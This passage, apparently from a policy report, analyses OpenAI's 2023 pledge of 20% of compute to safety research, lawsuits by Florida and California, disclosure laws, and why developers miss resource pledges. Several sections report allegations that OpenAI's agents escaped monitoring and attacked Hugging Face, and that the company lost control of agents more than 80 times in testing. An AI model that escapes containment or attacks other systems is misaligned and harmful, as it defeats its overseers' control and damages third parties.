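| Charity law | Mainly state attorneys general | Misuse of a charity's assets | Court orders over its money and directors |
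| Laws on frontier AI | State attorneys general, or the European Commission | Failure to publish, report or follow safety plans | Fines |

### Florida's use of the 20% pledge

Under Florida's consumer law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) is mostly about harm to ChatGPT users, but a part about Altman's management describes the promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power and alleges that the company provided only 1% to 2%.

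The pledge plays a small part in the case. Florida lists five kinds of deception, such as claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, and the pledge isn't among them. The state does rely on all its factual claims for every count, but a judge could rule in its favour without deciding whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

Florida also dates the pledge to 2022 instead of July 2023 and leaves out the words "secured to date". Its evidence for the 1% to 2% figure is the New Yorker's article, so the suit adds no new proof. If the case reaches discovery, when each side has to hand over documents, Florida could get new evidence by asking for the Superalignment team's compute budgets.

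The law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation that a company knew or should have known was deceptive. The total depends on what counts as one violation. If the pledge counted once, the maximum would be $10,000, though the promise may have been worth more than a billion dollars. If it counted once for each of a million Florida users, the maximum would be $10 billion.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

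California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can use it against a statement likely to deceive the public, and does not have to prove that anyone believed the statement. Private citizens can sue under it only if they have lost money or property. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

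The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* challenges OpenAI's statements about monitoring and containment. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction does not mention any promise of compute, staff or money, and neither do press accounts of the 31-page filing, such as AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

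Bonta's choice of statements makes sense because a company's claim that it monitors its tests describes current practice, and the company's own records can prove it false. A promise to spend compute over four years is much harder to disprove.

The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It also wants a court order that would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reported. Such an order could make OpenAI spend a lot more on safety, but the money would go to containing current models rather than to the research it promised in 2023.

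No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit seemed to target OpenAI for a problem that all the big AI companies have found, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand it. His reply may help OpenAI rebut the charge that it was unusually careless, but it doesn't address whether the company's assurances were misleading.

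### How the 20% pledge would fare in court

To show that the 2023 announcement was deceptive, a state would generally have to prove that when OpenAI made the pledge, it did not intend to keep it or had no reasonable basis for it. Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic would help. But Sutskever and Leike wrote the announcement, and Leike seems to have believed it, so the state would have to show that the executives who controlled the chips never meant to provide them.

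Some promises are too vague for anyone to show that they were broken. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI wrote that it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to intervene when models misbehave. OpenAI gave no amount or starting figure, so almost any increase would match that statement. The 20% pledge is far more specific, but OpenAI could still argue that it planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year.

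That argument would work better in a contract case than in a consumer case. In a contract case, a judge looks for what the two sides agreed, and an unclear term can make the contract unenforceable. The test in consumer law is what a reasonable member of the public would have understood. Few readers in July 2023 would have expected 1% or 2% a year followed by a very large final year, so the pledge's vagueness could count against OpenAI in a consumer case.

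OpenAI might also argue that the announcement was about research and had nothing to do with selling ChatGPT. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), when it held that a company's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech. Nike settled the next year, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

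Harm to consumers would be harder to establish, especially in Florida. Someone who paid for ChatGPT in 2023 got the product they paid for, regardless of what resources the alignment researchers received. The state could argue that some people chose ChatGPT because they thought OpenAI took safety more seriously than its rivals, but it would need evidence that the pledge influenced them.

California's Unfair Competition Law also gives the state only four years to sue. For the announcement itself, that probably means until July 2027, the month the pledge ends. If a court accepted the back-loaded schedule, the state could not prove a breach until around the time that deadline passed.

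OpenAI's later statements may therefore be easier to challenge. In 2024, its chief strategy officer told senators that the company was continuing to uphold the commitment, a claim about the present that budget records could contradict. But he had widened the commitment to AI safety in general, which leaves OpenAI a lot of room to decide what counts toward it.

Contract law offers little way to enforce the pledge, because OpenAI made it to the public and got nothing specific in return. A researcher who gave up another job because of the pledge might have a claim, but the compensation would cover the researcher's own losses and would not provide the promised computing power.

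### What a company tells investors

US securities law is stricter about what a company writes in its prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus contained a false statement that mattered to investors. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 listing, so if a false statement in its prospectus caused the shares to fall 10% below the offer price, buyers could claim up to about $8.1 billion, far more than most consumer penalties.

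Investors who sue over a broken pledge have to show a loss, and a developer that spends less on safety than it promised usually saves money. A claim becomes realistic mainly after an accident. Suppose Larkfield wrote in its prospectus that it used 15% of its compute for safety research, and its shares then fell because one of its models had attacked another company. If it had really used 3%, investors could argue that Larkfield had hidden the risk.

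The threat of such claims also makes companies careful about what they promise. Anthropic's prospectus describes its co-founders' pledge to donate 80% of their shares as non-binding, which makes it very hard for an investor to claim to have relied on it. OpenAI will face the same choice if it lists in 2027 as planned. Its lawyers would want to see the compute figures before it repeated the 20% pledge in its prospectus, and it would probably leave the pledge out.

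Shareholders have one other option because OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Once such a company is listed, investors who together hold at least $2 million of its shares can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. But judges give directors wide discretion, and a missed compute target alone would probably not be enough to win.

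### The attorneys general and the OpenAI Foundation

State attorneys general oversee charities, including OpenAI's parent. In a 2025 letter described in Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board that its restructuring plan was "subject to review" because OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California. Anthropic has no charitable parent, so this oversight doesn't apply to it.

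Outsiders can usually only ask an attorney general to act. In April 2025, ten former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's restructuring (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*). A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation asked California to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. The attorneys general did neither, but OpenAI needed their approval, and they used this to obtain 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has followed the restructuring.

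California put its terms in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware issued a statement of no objection. The main terms concern who makes decisions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- Only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of its safety committee, could not also sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
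- The attorneys general get advance notice of major governance changes.

State AG Report, which covers attorneys general, also lists the nonprofit's continued access to OpenAI's research, intellectual property and "operational resources". This is the closest to a promise of resources among the Delaware terms it lists, and it specifies no amount.

The rule on safety decisions could matter more for compute. If dividing chips between alignment research and products counts as a safety decision, a director who cut the researchers' share to increase revenue would break the agreement. Nobody seems to have tested this reading, and OpenAI could reply that budgets are ordinary business decisions. Critics also doubt the nonprofit's independence. *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (Route Fifty, 2025), by a CalMatters reporter, says that OpenAI had not answered questions about how it would protect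 that independence.

The foundation's own pledge of $25 billion is also hard to enforce through charity law. An attorney general could act if the directors used the money for private benefit, but charities have wide discretion over how quickly they spend, and the foundation never set a schedule.

### Whether the law requires disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. It does not require them to disclose how much compute, staff or money they give to safety. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and does not require that disclosure either.

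SB 53 could still make a voluntary pledge enforceable. A developer that committed a share of its compute to safety research in its published framework would arguably have a legal duty to provide it, because the law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The developer could later change the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which may be too low. In the invented 2027 accounts for Larkfield, the company missed its 15% pledge in the third quarter by 1.5 million chip-hours, which would have cost $3 million at $2 an hour. If the missed quarter counted as one violation, Larkfield would save $2 million even after paying the maximum fine.

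In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, with a new model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI denied it. The group could not sue under SB 53 because only the state's attorney general can.

The European Union goes a little further. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record the total compute they used for training and show it to regulators on request, but they don't have to say how much of it went to safety. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models commits companies to give the people who manage serious risks appropriate staff, money and compute. The code sets no minimum and doesn't require companies to publish the amounts. Still, a regulator who asked whether a safety team's resources were "appropriate" would have a reason to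 look at its compute budget.

### Pressure outside the courts

Officials often ask questions before they sue. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack in early August 2026 (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later Alabama, one of the fifteen, announced a subpoena, which, unlike a letter, a court can enforce. But California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

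Five senators asked about the 20% pledge in 2024. They got a reply within nine days, but it contained no figures, and they couldn't compel disclosure of any without the support of a committee.

Departing employees have revealed much more. In an email to OpenAI's board before his team closed, quoted in Florida's complaint, Leike wrote that the company was "going off the rails on its mission". He ranked its priorities as product and revenue first, capabilities second, and alignment and safety third. The email would be useful in court because he wrote it at the time and to the people responsible.

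Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged such disclosures with a non-disparagement clause that put departing employees' vested shares at risk. Kahn reported that employees who refused to sign would also forfeit their shares. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and invited former employees to contact him if they were worried about agreements they had signed.

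The ban on acknowledging the clause made it more effective, because outsiders who heard no complaints about compute from former staff could reasonably have concluded that there was nothing to complain about. An agreement like this can't lawfully stop someone from testifying truthfully under subpoena, but an attorney general has to know whom to subpoena.

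## Why a developer may not keep a pledge

No court or regulator has yet penalised a developer for missing a resource pledge, so whether a pledge is kept has depended on what the company wants when the resources are due. At least five explanations could account for the small share of compute that OpenAI's Superalignment team received, and each gives reason to expect different events inside the company.

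| Explanation | What the record should show if it is true |
|---|---|
| Compute became more valuable after the promise | The team's access starts out good and worsens as demand rises |
| Managers chose the cheapest reading of the wording | They settle on an interpretation and use it to defend the small budget |
| The team lost its sponsor | Access drops sharply after November 2023 |
| OpenAI changed its mind about which research was useful | The compute goes to other safety work |
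| OpenAI never meant the promise | Nobody plans for the 20%, even at the start |

### Testing the explanations against the OpenAI case

Rising demand for compute could explain why the team's access got worse, but not why it was never close to 20%. ChatGPT had been available for seven months when OpenAI made the pledge, so the company's executives already knew that serving customers took a lot of chips. The pledge was also for a fixed amount of compute, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled during 2024, which should have made the pledge easier to keep over time. Demand may still have limited the team's access in its first months, when many of the chips on order had probably not arrived.

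The vague wording allowed managers to read the pledge narrowly, but nobody has reported a manager using such a reading to justify the team's budget. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly answered that the commitment had never been realistic. If managers had settled on the back-loaded schedule, she could have told him that the rest was coming in the fourth year. The wording seems to have helped OpenAI defend itself later more than it influenced managers' decisions at the time.

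Sutskever's loss of influence fits the decline after November 2023 well. Some reports said he was still leading the team remotely that winter, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving. His loss of influence can't explain the shortage in the four months before November, when the team still had a co-founder and board member to argue for it.

OpenAI may also have decided that research on superintelligence was less useful than testing the models it was building. Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike tended toward this view. Altman later told the New Yorker that "my vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He defended his shifting commitments by saying that the field changes extremely quickly. A company can reasonably change its mind about research, but these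 statements all came after the team had run short of chips, so they could be justifications after the fact. If OpenAI had changed its mind, it could also have amended the pledge in public, but it told senators in July 2024 that it was still upholding it. The best test would be whether the missing compute went to other safety teams, but OpenAI has not published the figures.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI never meant to keep its promise. The team got its chips through the ordinary quarterly budget, and one source said it was short of them from the start. According to New Yorker passages quoted by thezvi, Altman had talked of endowing a prize but began to favour an in-house team in the spring of 2023. Outsiders would have noticed if a prize was never paid, but only staff could see how many chips a team received. Leike told the magazine that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention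 tool".

thezvi concludes that Superalignment "was always fake". The quoted evidence supports something weaker. Leike's remark describes an effect of the announcement, and a sincere promise would have kept researchers at the company too. Murati's remark, if accurate, gives her view of the pledge but does not show what Altman believed when OpenAI announced it.

The evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI's leaders never meant to keep the pledge or meant to keep it but never planned for it. Either would explain why there was no metric, no reserved chips and a shortage from the first month. The first quarterly compute budget after July 2023 would help answer this, especially alongside the messages managers exchanged while drafting it. An entry for the pledge that someone later cut would suggest the leaders changed their minds, but a budget without one would fit either explanation. It is also hard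 to tell how much of the worsening after November came from Sutskever's fall and how much from rising demand, because both happened at about the same time.

The simplest explanation that fits all of this is that OpenAI announced an amount without deciding how to deliver it, and the team's position then got worse when it lost Sutskever.

### The commitment problem

A promise can fail even if everyone involved was sincere. Economists speak of a commitment problem when someone wants to make a promise today but will want to break it when the time comes, and has no way of binding themselves. For a compute pledge the argument has four premises:

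1. A developer makes the promise when doing so is cheap.
2. The cost of keeping it grows with demand for compute.
3. Rivals don't share the cost.
4. Nobody outside the company can see the accounts.

If all four are true, the developer will eventually gain by delivering less than it promised. The choice can be written as a rule. A company that looks only at its own costs and benefits keeps the pledge if

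$$c < b + pL$$

where *c* is what it could earn by using the chips for something else, *b* is what the safety research is worth to the company, *p* is the chance that outsiders find out about a shortfall, and *L* is what the company loses if they do.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, promises its safety team 1,000 chips for a year, or 8.76 million chip-hours. The research is worth $10 million to Larkfield, and being exposed for breaking the promise would cost it $100 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, keeping the promise is worth $20 million. At $2 an hour, the chips could earn $17.5 million elsewhere, so Larkfield keeps the promise. If customers start paying $5 an hour, the chips could earn $43.8 million, and Larkfield breaks the promise even though its staff are as honest as before. At that price, it would keep the promise only if the chance of exposure were above about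 a third.

### Objections to the four premises

**A pledge brings benefits before most of the resources are due.** OpenAI's 20% pledge had immediate benefits, including keeping researchers, while the compute was to be provided over four years. Leike's account suggests the pledge was still a significant commitment when made, because he said a much larger share would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could still train leading models.

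Developers have also made sacrifices without pledging them first. When OpenAI announced its slowdown in August 2026, it had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic likewise did not report that it had moved 150 engineers to security and related work until most of them had gone back. Making the sacrifice before taking credit for it is a good way around the commitment problem, but it doesn't help researchers who need to know now how many chips they will have in three years.

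**The cost of keeping a pledge grows with demand for compute.** This is true of a pledge to give a share of current compute, but less so of a fixed amount like OpenAI's. Chips also lose value as newer ones arrive, and some can't easily be moved to work that earns more. Gan quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Giving such chips to researchers would cost little, which makes a pledge easier to keep but also makes it easier to keep with poor hardware, as the Superalignment team's old chips show.

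OpenAI's new monitoring, which adds about 20% to its compute costs, is a better counterexample, because the company added it when its chips were very valuable. In terms of the rule, *b* had risen along with *c*, since monitoring would help protect OpenAI from another accident like the recent attack on Hugging Face. Research on aligning systems that don't exist yet has no such immediate benefit, so its budget is more likely to be cut when chips become scarce.

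**Rivals don't make the same sacrifice.** This premise has a lot of theory behind it. Gan cites a series of models, going back to 2016, of why developers in a race may neglect safety. In one, the racers divide the compute they buy between safety and performance. The premise also seems to have been accurate in August 2026. Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI did, and PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's speed. OpenAI paused anyway, so a company will sometimes make a sacrifice that its rivals don't. However, the training pause lasted two weeks and followed an attack by OpenAI's own models, which is very different from giving up a fifth of the company's 2023 chips for four years.

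Competition can also lead developers to make pledges. Within days of Anthropic pledging to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people working inside the company for four months. thezvi gives OpenAI credit for doing this without being forced to, but points out that the access so far falls well short of an employee's. OpenAI's announcement of the agreements did not mention Altman's pledge.

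Outsiders couldn't see OpenAI's budget, but staff told reporters about the shortfall within a year, so the chance of exposure, *p*, was quite high. The weak part of the rule was *L*, the loss from exposure, since OpenAI's business kept growing and its valuation rose.

The main penalty was probably the loss of staff. Besides Leike and Sutskever, at least six AI safety researchers from different teams had left OpenAI in the months before Kahn's report. One of them, Kokotajlo, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in the company's leaders. Such departures hurt a frontier developer because it depends on people who are hard to replace. But Kokotajlo's complaint was about how OpenAI would handle AGI, and of the reported departures, only Leike's has a clear link to the missing compute.

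The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. The others hold well for long-term research but less well for work that protects the company now. The argument explains why a pledge like OpenAI's is fragile, but it doesn't show that any particular pledge will fail.

### How 16 companies did on their White House commitments

OpenAI's pledge can be compared with a larger group of commitments. In July 2023, the month of the Superalignment announcement, OpenAI and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights and researching societal risks.

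Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no indicators from the commitments. A company got one point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. The researchers used only documents available by the end of 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

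The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, and Apple came last with four. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. The members may have done more, or they may have published more about what they did.

The averages also depend on how the researchers scored companies to which a commitment hardly applied. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks. For the security of model weights, the paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 23% in another. The higher figure includes full marks for Palantir, which the researchers assumed was not a frontier developer, and this accounts for the whole difference.

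The commitment closest to OpenAI's compute pledge concerned research on societal risks. The average there was 55%, and OpenAI scored 75%.

| Indicator | Companies with the point, of 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | No | No | No |
| Advance AI safety research | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advance privacy | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protect children | 11 | Yes | Yes | No |
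| Score | 55% on average | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Anthropic, which was founded by safety researchers, has the same score as Apple, which mainly sells phones and computers. A company earned the safety research point by producing any amount of safety research or tools for it. Nvidia earned the point for an open-source toolkit, and OpenAI earned it for its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't specify any amount of research.

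The score therefore can't show whether OpenAI delivered its 20%. OpenAI would have scored 75% whether it gave the Superalignment team every chip it promised or none, because the Preparedness Framework would have earned the point anyway. Kahn's investigation came out seven months before the cut-off date, but the rules excluded it because it was a press report.

The indicator on trust and safety teams comes closest to measuring resources, since it requires a company to give such a team enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, an AI start-up, earned the point. Both did so by building safety checks into their product launches and letting their teams block malicious users, which is evidence of authority but not of budgets. OpenAI did not earn the point because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team.

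Wang and colleagues write that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing any evidence, so a score of zero does not prove that it broke the commitment. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point on protecting children for its work with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The 53% is best understood as the share of commitments for which companies had published at least minimal evidence, not the share they kept.

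### What a few cases can support

Journalists report broken promises more often than kept ones, so the known cases probably make developers look worse than they are. Suppose companies make 100 pledges and break 20. If the press covers 15 of the 20 broken pledges and 8 of the 80 kept ones, readers would conclude that companies break about 65% of their pledges, when they actually break 20%.

Several outlets can also report a figure that comes from a single investigation. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* repeated the figure of 1 to 2% from the New Yorker's investigation and attributed it to "four employees", while the New Yorker had described four people who worked on the team or closely with it.

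There is also a bias in the other direction, because people can report a broken pledge only if they notice it. If a company promises compute for "safety" in general, instead of to a named team, nobody may be in a position to notice a shortfall, and the pledge will never appear on a list of broken ones. The published cases cannot show which bias is larger.

Even without bias, one case is weak evidence of how often pledges fail. If we treat OpenAI's pledge as a random draw from all large compute pledges, count it as broken, and assume beforehand that every failure rate was equally likely, the 95% credible interval for the failure rate runs from 16% to 99%. Adding OpenAI's promise to evaluators doesn't narrow the range much, because the same company and chief executive made both promises.

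Any developer could fall short as OpenAI did if it has no agreed way to calculate the pledged amount and sets its compute budget every quarter. Someone judging a new pledge can check for both conditions on the day it is announced, without knowing how often other companies have kept their pledges.
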